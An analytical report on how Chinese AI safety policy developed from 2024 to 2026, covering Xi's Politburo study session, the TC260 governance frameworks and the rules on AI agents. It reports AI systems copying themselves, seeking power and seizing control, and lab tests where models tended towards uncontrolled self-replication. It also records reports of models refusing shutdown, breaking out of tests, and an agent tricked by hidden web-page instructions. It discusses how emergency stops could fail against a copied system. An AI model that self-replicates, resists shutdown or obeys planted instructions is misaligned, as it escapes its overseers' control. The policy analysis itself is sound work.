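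The risk paragraph takes up about 110 of the readout's roughly 1,020 Chinese characters. Xi spent far more of his speech on how China could catch up. He acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies and called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. He wanted companies to lead in turning research into products, and he promised support through taxation, government purchasing, finance and education. The headline mentions self-reliance and practical applications, and its only hint of risk is the phrase "healthy and orderly development". The readout first uses "controllable" for China's AI hardware and software, which should be *zizhu kekong*, or free of foreign dependence, and three paragraphs later for AI itself, which should be safe, reliable and controllable.

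The most likely reason for holding the session that spring was also economic. The start-up DeepSeek had released models in December and January that impressed the industry. ChinaTalk estimates that if officials began planning in January, the usual few months of preparation would have led to a session in April.

Still, a tenth of a Politburo readout is a lot for AI safety, which Wagner and Zhou note usually gets a sentence or two in documents at this level. Other senior officials had also begun to speak more strongly about AI risks. In January the vice premier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum that disorderly international competition in AI could become a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. He compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence, as Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).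 Ten days before the session, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that AI was increasing technological risks and that China should strengthen its risk assessment and prevention. Xi's stronger language was therefore part of a trend among officials, and may not have had any single source.

### Zheng Nanning

The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and its president from 2003 to 2014. He works on computer vision, pattern recognition and computing architecture, and more recently on robots that can handle uncertainty in the physical world. He also set up one of China's first undergraduate degrees in AI. He had been a chief scientist in the 863 Program, a long-running national technology plan, and a delegate to three Party congresses. Zheng had rarely discussed large models in public, and Toner saw the choice of an "old-school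 machine learning researcher" as another sign that the Politburo wasn't especially interested in the newest systems.

Zheng's recorded views on risk before the session were moderate. He had called AI a double-edged sword and observed that technology had sometimes held societies back and "even cause[d] disasters for humanity". He wanted philosophers, lawyers and other humanities scholars to help deal with AI's risks, and he asked scientists neither to exaggerate progress nor to play it down. Between 2016 and 2021 he also listed three great research challenges for the field, the last of which was to give machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour. Gao Wen's group, by contrast, treated machine consciousness as a source of danger in their 2021 paper.

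Zheng sounded more worried three months after the session, when he spoke at the World AI Conference in July 2025. He said that AI was beginning to show an ability to improve itself, and argued that once it controlled its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage, but would probably weaken human oversight and make their systems harder to explain. His warning is very close to the one in Gao's paper, although it took up only one slide of a talk about how AI systems come to understand goals and make plans.

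He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, but the July talk does not establish that he did. Concordia AI, which covered the conference, says he had not previously spoken in public about frontier AI safety, and he could have formed or hardened his view after April.

Gao also lectured before he gave his clearest warning. When he spoke in 2018, he was on the committee that advised on China's national AI plan, and the paper on runaway AI came three years later. ChinaTalk, writing before Zheng's July speech, argued that Xi's "hand-chosen experts on AI" resembled Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio more than Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who dismisses such fears. But Gao and Zheng both gave their clearest warnings after they had lectured, so the dates don't support the idea that the Party chose them for these views. When they were chosen, both were eminent computer scientists with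 a record of service to the state. If anything, their later warnings suggest that respected Chinese computer scientists can come to share these fears without belonging to the circle around Andrew Yao and Xue.

According to ChinaTalk, Xue has lectured at three Politburo sessions, none of them on AI. The most recent, in 2019, was on emergency management.

### Testing "international public good"

Near the end of his speech, Xi said that AI "can be an international public good that benefits humanity". In the DigiChina forum, Singer wrote that this terminology was "directly borrowed" from texts such as the 2024 Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. ChinaTalk wrote that the phrase had plausibly come from Xue, who had led the report on AI safety as a global public good and signed the Venice statement.

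One piece of evidence for the idea is that the economists' term for a public good, 公共产品, appears in both the readout and the Chinese version of the Venice statement. Xue had used the term first and had the standing to be heard. Concordia AI also found no earlier case of the Chinese government applying the term to AI.

Xi applied the term "public good" to AI itself, whereas Xue and the Venice group apply it to safety. His next sentences are about helping countries in the Global South build their technological capabilities and closing the "global intelligence divide". He was concerned that poorer countries might get too little AI, which is separate from the scientists' fear that safety would be inadequate in all countries, and a government could accept either argument and reject the other.

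The adjective differs too. Xi said "international" (国际), while the scientists say "global" (全球). ChinaTalk points out that Xinhua's English report translated Xi's word as "global", which made the two phrases look more alike to foreign readers than they were. CSET and CSIS both use "international". In ChinaTalk's view, "global" refers to the world as a single whole, while "international" refers to dealings between nations, which can favour some partners over others. ChinaTalk's cynical paraphrase is that countries that work with China on AI will get a good deal. The rest of Xi's paragraph supports this reading, though the adjective alone would be weak evidence for it.

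Later documents used "public good" in Xi's sense. The government's "AI+" plan, as summarised in OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*, also calls AI a public good and proposes bridging the divide by exporting Chinese AI. An official may have noticed the term in Xue's report, and the speechwriters may then have given it a new use, leaving out his argument for paying jointly for safety.

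### Testing "early warning"

The other proposed borrowing, unlike the first, concerns risk. ChinaTalk noticed that Xi's call for "technology monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" resembled a passage in the material CnAISDA handed out in Paris in February 2025, in which the association hoped to set "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to ...".

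The timing fits, but the only shared wording is the two-character term 预警 ("early warning"). Xi didn't mention thresholds or catastrophic or existential risks. Early warning is also a standard term in Chinese emergency management, and a document from that field contains all three of Xi's functions.

On February 25, two weeks after the Paris summit, the Central Committee and the State Council published a new National Emergency Response Plan to replace the one from 2005. It covers floods, earthquakes, industrial accidents, epidemics and unrest, and it deals with monitoring, warning and response in the same order as Xi's list:

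| Xi, April 2025 | The emergency plan, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technical monitoring (技术监测) | Officials monitor (监测) a long list of hazards for early signs of trouble. "AI safety" (人工智能安全) is the last item. |
| Risk early warning (风险预警) | Warnings (预警) come in four colours, from blue to red, and authorities can evacuate people or close public places. |
| Emergency response (应急响应) | Responses (应急响应) also have four levels, and serious incidents go to higher levels of government. |

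In the published text, AI safety appears only in that list, after weather, infectious diseases, food and drugs, financial anomalies and data security. AI isn't among the types of emergency the plan defines, so a disaster caused by AI would have to fit under an existing heading. The accidents category covers nuclear accidents and cybersecurity failures. The plan assigns cybersecurity, data and information incidents to the CAC's Party office but doesn't make any agency responsible for AI. Under one rule that could apply to frontier AI, authorities should quickly step up their response to extreme events that are improbable but very dangerous.

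Three days later the Politburo held another study session, on building a safer China. Concordia AI reports that the session placed AI risks under public security, together with disaster prevention, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, and called for prevention in advance. The Third Plenum decision had grouped AI with nearly the same issues. So when Xi asked in April for monitoring, warning and response, he was asking for what the state already did about other public dangers. The Politburo had discussed AI as one of those dangers eight weeks before.

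This makes the emergency system much more likely than CnAISDA to be the source of the wording. The plan needed approval from both the Central Committee and the State Council and must have taken months to write, so its mention of AI was probably written before CnAISDA launched in Paris. CnAISDA's text could have encouraged somebody to include early warning in Xi's speech, but the speech can be explained without it.

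Ruling out CnAISDA doesn't rule out its founders. Wagner and Zhou trace similar mechanisms to the ethical norms of 2021, in which Xue's committee had asked for early warning systems and emergency plans for AI. Two years earlier, Xue had taught the Politburo about emergency management. He is one of very few people with a known connection to both AI and emergency management, and he might have helped officials to see AI as something to watch and prepare for, like an epidemic. He might equally have used the vocabulary in 2021 because Chinese officials already talked about every hazard that way. No one involved in writing the plan or the speech has said where the item on AI came from.

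### The emergency guidelines of September 2025

TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, published five months after the session, are the clearest example of Xi's three functions in practice. AI Safety in China interprets them as an effort to apply emergency management to AI, as Xi had asked. But his request can't have prompted the project, because the public consultation on TC260's draft ended on December 31, 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. The standards committee was working on AI emergencies before the national plan mentioned AI and before CnAISDA existed.

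The guidelines are for companies that offer generative AI services. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that they cover ten categories of incident. Companies rank each incident by the importance of the service and data affected, their own business losses and the harm to society.

Monitoring covers a model's inputs, outputs and parameters, as well as system traffic, with automatic alerts when something looks wrong. The company may respond by suspending the service or retraining the model, and it audits what happened afterwards. Most of this follows China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents.

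The scientists' thresholds concern what a model can do, while these alerts notify a company that a service already in use has gone wrong. The example closest to a dangerous capability is a chatbot that shares hacking techniques, which counts as a content incident, along with illegal speech.

Suspending the service would also do little against loss of control, which the guidelines leave out. In such an incident, the company may be unable to switch its system off. Concordia AI hopes that the response teams and reporting channels could later be used for frontier risks as well. They might be, but someone would first have to add those risks to the list of things to report.

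## The AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 and 2.0

In version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, dated September 15, 2025, TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of AI governance, though its guidelines on AI emergencies, which came a week later, leave out loss of control. Version 1.0, dated September 9, 2024, already had a sentence about AI taking control from people. Neither version is binding, but the committee plans its standards around them, and they describe dangers that Xi and the Central Committee had mentioned only in general terms. They are also long and technical enough that an expert's contribution might be recognisable.

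### One sentence in version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists 26 risks. Half come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or stolen model parameters, and half from the way people use it. The last is that AI may become uncontrollable in the future. The framework devotes one sentence to this risk, describing a system that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power and tries to "seize control from humans".

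The first two steps would make a system harder to stop. A system with its own computing power or money could keep running after its developer cut it off, and if it had copies on other machines, shutting down one of them would not be enough. Self-awareness fits the list less well, because a system could copy itself to another server without it, simply to finish a task. The drafters don't explain whether they see self-awareness as a necessary step or just another worrying sign, or why a system would seek power.

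They put this risk under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing views of employment, fertility and education, and proposed little to address it. A table at the end matches each risk with technical countermeasures. The only one listed for uncontrollable AI is efficient emergency controls for systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and other sensitive fields. Such controls could help a hospital if its diagnostic system failed, but they wouldn't help a developer if a new model escaped during testing. AI Safety in China noted at the time that the technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at frontier risks.

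Version 1.0 does contain more relevant measures, but the table doesn't connect them to the scenario. Version 1.0 says developers should have reliable "alignment algorithms", meaning methods for making a system's behaviour fit human values, and should be able to return a commercial model to an earlier version. It also says researchers should work on explaining how AI reaches its decisions, and it proposes registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a certain threshold. The scientists at Ditchley Park had asked for much the same kind of registration, but it is so common in China that the drafters could easily have thought of it themselves.

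The framework also says that users in those sensitive fields should make sure AI operates "under human authorization" and stays under human control, and that they should be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. By 2023, Chinese diplomats had already been asking the organisations that develop AI to ensure human control.

### What changed in a year

In the preface to version 2.0, the drafters explain that AI had advanced "beyond expectation", according to Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. They mention reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and small but capable open-source models that are much easier to deploy. These are the changes most relevant to frontier risk:

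| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway AI | A system gets resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | The same steps, after a sudden leap in intelligence |
| Principles | Four, none on human control | A new one on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control |
| Weapons | AI lowers the skill that non-experts need | Also explains how AI systems come to have the knowledge |
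| Human control | A duty of users in sensitive fields | First item in a new appendix on trustworthy AI |
| Emergency stops | General emergency controls in sensitive fields | Circuit breakers and one-click controls |
| Grading | A proposal to grade AI systems | Three factors and five levels of risk |

The loss-of-control scenario is nearly the same as before, except for how it starts. In Jiang's translation, the drafters cannot rule out "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence", after which a system might follow the same steps as in the earlier scenario and compete with humanity for control.

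A sudden leap in ability would make the danger much harder to guard against. If models improve gradually, developers can test each one and stop when it shows an alarming ability, such as copying its own files. A system that improves suddenly could gain several such abilities between tests, so safeguards would have to be ready before anyone had seen the danger.

The drafters don't say what would cause the leap. Gao Wen's group had suggested in 2021 that AI designing better AI could cause one, and Zheng Nanning had warned in July 2025 that AI in control of its own training could go beyond human forecasts. Either idea could have inspired the addition. But the drafters also describe the previous year's progress as "beyond expectation", so they may simply have been surprised by reasoning models and expected to be surprised again.

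The new principle is probably the more important change, because a principle should apply to the whole document, while a developer could dismiss the last of 26 risks as remote. Version 1.0's four principles covered caution, quick adjustment, the combination of technology with management, and international openness.

The drafters also added a third category, "derivative" risks, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. Under this category, Jiang discusses the runaway scenario, in which AI competes with humanity for control, along with falling demand for labour, data centres' use of electricity and water, and people's emotional dependence on chatbots. The scenario has little in common with these other risks, or with discrimination, which it was grouped with earlier.

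The phrase "loss of control" has several meanings in these documents. In the official English text of version 1.0, it can refer to an ordinary malfunction that occurs when someone misuses or attacks an AI system in a car or a clinic. Version 2.0 refers to loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the danger comes from the user and the AI system may be doing exactly what the user asks.

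Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a system no longer following set rules or people's wishes and people no longer being able to operate or manage it. A system that escaped its developers would fit both descriptions, but the weapons passage fits neither. Counting how often "loss of control" appears would therefore exaggerate how much of version 2.0 is about runaway AI.

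### Weapons knowledge

Version 1.0 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also warns that AI could help people build cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically.

Version 2.0 notes that developers train models on very broad data, which may include the basics of weapons science. It warns that extremists or terrorists could exploit this knowledge, as well as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents to answer a question. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI models inevitably take in such dual-use knowledge during training.

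The countermeasure has changed much less. Sheehan and Singer quote an instruction in version 2.0 to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training, but version 1.0 had the same instruction in almost the same words. The instruction also addresses only part of the problem, because a model that wasn't trained on a paper about nerve agents could still retrieve one later. Version 1.0 has two other measures that are more useful here, under which companies should remove features that people might abuse and be able to trace what their systems are used for.

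Open-source models get much more attention in version 2.0. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and modify it. The drafters expect this to make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer consider this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights, but they find the proposed remedy unsatisfying, which is to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from one model to others built on it. That might catch accidental flaws, but a criminal who has removed a model's safeguards is unlikely to submit it for assessment.

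### Circuit breakers and the final decision

The new appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", starts with human control. It says AI systems should have a control mechanism at critical stages that lets people "retain the final decision-making authority". To counter loss of control, the framework also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

Judging by their names, the circuit breaker and one-click control are two kinds of emergency stop. A household circuit breaker cuts the current automatically when it passes a limit, and the AI equivalent might suspend an agent that tried to open a thousand bank accounts in a minute. One-click control would presumably let a person immediately halt a system or take over from it.

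Both are more specific than anything in version 1.0, but it's unclear how well they would work in the drafters' own scenario. A circuit breaker needs a measurable sign of trouble, and a person has to know when to click. Both also require that the operator can reach the machines the system is running on. If the system had already copied itself elsewhere, the operator might stop one copy and leave the rest running. Open-source models raise the same problem. These tools would therefore be most useful after a system had begun to misbehave but before it had spread.

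The sentence about final authority departs less from earlier policy. In its 2021 norms, the science ministry's committee had already given people the right to halt an AI system at any time. A hospital could meet this requirement by having a doctor approve every diagnosis. If a system deceived the doctor or acted without approval, the hospital would need the emergency stops.

### Grading an AI system

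Version 1.0 proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses. Version 2.0 assesses risk by three factors: the system's level of intelligence, its application and its scale of use. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the five resulting levels in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk.

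The drafters want regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme, so any worked example involves guesswork. Suppose a company sells an AI system for running electricity grids.

- **Level of intelligence:** A version that only forecasts demand, and leaves the decisions to an engineer, would rank fairly low. An agent that makes its own plans and switches power lines on and off would rank much higher.
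- **Nature of the application:** Electricity is critical infrastructure, so a mistake could cut off a hospital. The same software would be far less sensitive if it managed the lights in a car park.
- **Scale:** One factory might use the system, or a whole province.

The forecasting tool in one factory might count as a moderate risk, while an agent running a province's grid would probably be a major or extremely serious one. An agent in one factory is harder to grade because it scores high on intelligence but low on scale. Its grade would depend on whether regulators averaged the factors or used only the worst one. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as still "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

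The grading system could also miss the systems that matter most for loss of control. Suppose the company has built a much more capable model but is still testing it in its own laboratory. The model has no customers and no particular application, so two of the three factors would suggest a low grade. Yet a model that could copy itself might do so during those tests. Regulators could fix this by letting a very high level of intelligence raise the grade regardless of the other factors. The registration threshold in version 1.0 would have covered such a model because it depended only on computing and reasoning capacity.

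### Who wrote the two versions

The official accounts name organisations but no individuals. The English text of version 1.0 names only TC260. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, TC260 led the work and gathered views from across the AI community.

The CAC's announcement describes a slightly different division of labour for version 2.0. China's computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) organised specialised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write it under the CAC's guidance, and TC260 issued it as a technical document. Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgements include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, along with leading research laboratories, universities and companies. Of these contributors, Sheehan and Singer name only Alibaba and Huawei.

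Neither they nor the CAC mention Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan or Zeng Yi, or any of their institutes. This is only weak evidence that the four had no part in the framework, because "leading research laboratories" and "universities" could easily include Tsinghua or the institute that Zeng directs. The Beijing city government set up Zeng's institute on September 3, 2024, six days before version 1.0 came out. That was too late for the institute to have contributed much to version 1.0, though Zeng could have contributed individually. By version 2.0, a year later, the institute would have been an obvious group to consult, especially as its deputy director was Wei Kai of CAICT.

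No drafter appears to have explained in public how the runaway scenario got into either version. China Daily reported that at the release of version 2.0, a CNCERT official spoke about global trends, the balance between innovation and governance, and cross-border cooperation. These themes are common in Chinese documents on AI.

In an interview with Xinhua four weeks before version 1.0, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, gave leaks of personal information, fake content and intellectual property violations as examples of AI misuse. TC260 didn't routinely mention longer-term risks either. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI pointed out in *AI Policy in China* that a draft standard from May 2024 had not specified any. The scenario therefore more likely came from technical experts who helped with the framework than from an instruction from the top of the CAC, though Zhuang may simply have left it out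 of one interview.

### Where the scenario may have come from

Several of its elements had appeared in statements by the scientists. The Beijing red lines of March 2024 covered replication and power seeking. In May, Yao, Zhang and Xue warned with Bengio and colleagues of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Both came early enough to influence version 1.0. The Venice meeting ended the day before TC260 published the framework, too late for its statement to have any influence.

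Self-awareness is missing from the Beijing red lines but was prominent in the 2021 paper by Gao's group, so the drafters may have combined an older Chinese worry with the newer international ones. The idea is also common in films about robots, so it need not have come from the paper. Replication and power seeking were common topics in AI safety research by 2024, and the drafters could have found them in many places. Nothing in the sentence is as distinctive as "deep synthesis" or the committee phrases in Xi's Initiative.

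The Party also had its own reason to include the scenario. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system outside human control would also be outside the Party's control. That could explain why officials were happy to keep the passage, but an official who only wanted to protect the Party's authority is unlikely to have come up with self-replication.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, may be another source for version 2.0. It is written for developers of general-purpose models and has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process. The risks include loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

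The laboratory's framework centers on two thresholds. A "red line" marks a level of danger that no developer should accept, and a "yellow line" marks an earlier warning sign. A model below both lines is in a green zone, and the developer can release it with continued monitoring. If a model is between the lines, the developer should add safeguards and limit who can use it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should stop developing or releasing it. The similarity to the Venice statement's early-warning thresholds is unsurprising, since people from the laboratory had signed that statement.

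One of the laboratory's researchers, Wang Yingchun, wrote a commentary on version 2.0 for the CAC's website. In July 2024 the laboratory's governance centre had set up a joint laboratory on AI safety and governance with a Shanghai centre that tests and certifies information security, AI Safety in China reported. The original laboratory also ran experiments on one part of the runaway scenario. In a paper that AI Safety in China summarises, its researchers put 21 language models in two situations where copying themselves might seem useful: a sudden rise in the system's workload and a cut in the model's own operating resources. They checked whether each model recognised the problem, formed the intention to copy itself, succeeded, and verified that the copy had done its job. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

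The laboratory's framework can't be the source of the idea of loss of control, because version 1.0 had included it ten months earlier. It could have influenced the additions of September 2025, but the two frameworks assess risk quite differently. The laboratory compares a model's capabilities with a limit, while TC260's grading scheme also takes into account what people use the model for and how many of them use it. If the drafters had relied heavily on the laboratory's work, version 2.0 would probably include its red and yellow lines and give more weight to unreleased models in its grading scheme. The drafters also had only two months after the laboratory's framework was published to rework a document that many organisations had to agree on, unless they had seen the text earlier.

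Geopolitechs is sceptical about scholars' influence in general, arguing that academics still debate AI governance intensely while the government has become more cautious, and that much of the debate seems to have little effect on policy. Its main example of that caution is the CAC's reluctance to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI. That reluctance may well have disappointed scholars who campaign for an AI law, but it is weak evidence about the influence of the engineers and policy researchers whom CNCERT invited to write a non-binding document. The CAC's announcement confirms that they took part directly in the drafting, but not who suggested which passage.

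### How Hong Yanqing and Wang Yingchun read version 2.0

Wang called version 2.0 a "major leap" in the logic of governance. In his view, the core objective had changed from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control. He argued that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also thought the coverage of extreme risks was one of the most important parts of the update. He wrote that version 2.0 brings "existential risks" into policy, such as AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. He described the new principle as a guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development.

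Wang's claim about the core objective seems too strong. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, most of which don't involve loss of control, and they expect political content to remain the Party's first concern. Hong's description is easier to defend, since he writes only that loss-of-control risks have entered policy considerations. But it still makes the document sound more definite than it is, because the drafters only decline to rule out loss of control.

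In the passages that Jiang and Sheehan and Singer report, neither man claims to have drafted any of version 2.0. Wang's emphasis may reflect his laboratory's research interests as much as the CAC's intentions. Still, the CAC put his commentary on its own website, so by the autumn of 2025 it was evidently comfortable with a scholar telling Chinese readers that its AI policy should protect the survival of humanity.

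### Foreign or Chinese readers

The passages on loss of control might be a diplomatic gesture, like China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration, if TC260 wrote the framework mainly for foreign readers, and there is some evidence that it did. Both versions refer to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and were released with an official English translation. Version 1.0 also supports an international AI governance institution within the United Nations and a greater say for developing countries, as Chinese diplomats do.

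State media also presented version 2.0 to foreigners as a contribution to the world. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) describes it as the Chinese government's response to both opportunities and growing risks. Hong said it brought China closer to international practice and offered "a China solution".

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese readers, and the circumstances of its release support this. The CAC launched version 2.0 during its annual cybersecurity week, an entirely domestic event. The United Nations General Assembly, which met the following week, would have been a much better occasion to impress foreign governments, but China used it to announce a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy. The contents also suit Chinese AI developers and users better than foreign diplomats. According to Geopolitechs,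 version 2.0 includes more than thirty measures for developing, deploying, operating and using AI, such as checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities and keeping logs.

Geopolitechs suggests the annual updates have another domestic purpose, preserving the CAC's influence over AI while it isn't issuing new binding rules. A regulator with that aim would want its framework to cover every risk that might become important, even unlikely ones, so that no other agency could claim them first. Including the runaway scenario would then be useful to the CAC even if nobody there expected it to happen.

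The argument that the framework was written for Chinese readers is strong for the document as a whole but weaker for the passages on frontier risk. Companies can act immediately on advice about logs and labels, but few Chinese companies in 2024 needed advice about self-aware AI. The frontier-risk passages may therefore have been included partly for foreign readers. The best test is whether TC260 tried to turn them into standards.

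### From the framework to technical standards

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)". It listed existing technical standards and those the committee would need to write to implement the framework, including possible standards on loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Concordia AI named the draft's inclusion of frontier risks as one of the main developments of that winter. Few people outside China read plans for Chinese technical standards, so these entries are the best evidence that the committee took the framework's passages on frontier risk seriously at home.

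The first standards served older priorities. By October 2025, Sheehan and Singer reported that standards from the plan on labelling AI-generated content were finished, but they mention none on loss of control. Labelling standards were easier to write because the CAC had years of experience with online content and companies already knew how to add a watermark. A standard on loss of control would have to specify how to test whether a model might copy itself or deceive its testers, and Sheehan and Singer note that the science of measuring these behaviours is still immature everywhere. Version 2.0 calls for a system of AI safety assessments, which would have to come before such a standard.

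A finished standard may not change much either. The national standard with the 31 content and security risks, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET's translation includes a note questioning how far officials can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models. Tests for loss of control would probably take longer than a bank of 2,000 questions, so companies would have even more reason to avoid them.

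Work on the grading scheme moved faster. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for classifying and grading risk. This gave experts outside the government an unusually open way to take part in the drafting while the criteria were still undecided. SESEC gives the title as "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application". If the standard covers only applications, as its title suggests, it will not grade powerful models that nobody outside the laboratory has used yet. TC260 had another opportunity to address such models in Framework 3.0, published in September 2026.

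## Framework 3.0 and the 2026 rules on AI agents

In 2024 TC260 put runaway AI last on a list of 26 risks, as something that might happen one day. Framework 3.0, released on September 14, 2026, reported that some models had already refused to shut down and that others had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. Between those dates, Chinese regulators started writing rules for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and operate other software on a person's behalf. An agent that goes wrong might delete a company's files or attack a server, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. Loss of control became a problem engineers could test for, partly because officials now used the term for smaller and more ordinary failures.

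### The May 2026 policy on agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, issued a joint policy on agents. They named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. The other risks they named were data poisoning (corrupting the information a system relies on), algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities.

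Under the policy, developers should get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. For example, if a company's purchasing agent orders from an unapproved supplier, the developer's monitoring should discover the orders, and an employee should be able to intervene by correcting the agent's instructions. If that fails, the company blocks the agent's access to the payment system, then recovers by cancelling the orders and restoring its records. In its emergency guidelines of September 2025, TC260 had asked for similar preparations but left out loss of control.

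Users should also learn what an agent has decided by itself, and they should keep the final say, a demand TC260 had already made in Framework 2.0.

The word "operational" suggests a fairly narrow meaning. Tsinghua CISS had distinguished a system that stops following its rules from one that people can no longer manage. The purchasing agent is out of control in the first sense, though anyone with the right password could switch it off. The scientists' dialogues were about the second sense. The four duties suit the first kind of failure well, but they help with the second only while the developer can still reach the machines running the agent.

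It's also unclear how binding the 2026 rules on AI agents are. The Standard says the "rules" "require" developers to do certain things, but another edition of the same report, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), calls them joint guidelines. They may amount to strong advice, though developers would want to stay on good terms with the three agencies that issued it.

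### OpenClaw and the new standards

The rapid spread of an agent called OpenClaw in China early in 2026 gave the agencies a reason to act. AI Safety in China describes the official warnings that followed. On February 5 the industry ministry's vulnerability database reported "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March the national cyber emergency team, CNCERT, warned that instructions hidden in a web page could trick the agent into leaking data, and that it might misunderstand what its user wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", using the software's nickname. The phrase soon drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote.

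Most of these dangers were ordinary cybersecurity problems. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction is following the wrong person's orders, not seeking power. But OpenClaw gave people with no technical training a system that could act by itself, and several agencies had to work out quickly what it might do.

Specialists had begun work on agents before most of the warnings. In early February thirteen Chinese companies signed safety commitments on agents, in an effort led by the industry alliance in which CAICT is prominent. On February 10 CAICT updated its AI safety benchmark, adding tests for agents and a "frontier safety" category that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. Testing has lagged behind the plan, and the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the benchmark. In its first results for 2026, which were about agents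 on personal devices, many of the agents struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

On March 20 TC260 set up WG9, a working group devoted to AI safety. A group on emerging technologies had previously covered AI safety alongside subjects such as quantum computing. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published its own framework of red and yellow lines in 2025. One of his four deputies is Wei Kai of CAICT, who signed the scientists' Shanghai statement and has served as deputy director of Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing. The other three come from CNCERT, from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and from a national centre that evaluates the security of information technology.

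Wei's post is much stronger evidence of access than anything known about versions 1.0 and 2.0, because it makes a signatory of an IDAIS statement one of the leaders of a group inside the committee that publishes the framework. Zhou used his position at the group's first meeting, on March 31, to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and to suggest that countries might recognise one another's safety tests.

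TC260's list of priorities for 2026, published four days later, was more conventional. It covered the grading of AI applications, companies' security capabilities, humanlike chat services, agent safety, guardrails, and data protection. The list doesn't mention loss of control by name, but it would most likely fall under "agent safety".

China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard on that subject. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. Most Chinese standards on AI are only recommended, so a mandatory one would be a considerable step. The standard could still have little to do with frontier risk. An inspector can easily check whether an agent has more permissions than it needs, but it's much harder to establish whether the agent would resist being switched off.

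Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wanted wider duties. In the spring they outlined a new version of their model AI law, which would require developers to guard against catastrophic crises set off by "technical loss of control" or cascading failures, and they explicitly extended this duty to agents. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported. He spoke only of research, though, and a draft could be years away.

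### What Framework 3.0 reports

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a year in which AI moved from "answering questions" to "performing tasks". It says that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve recursively. It adds that people should be vigilant about whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond human forecasts and control.

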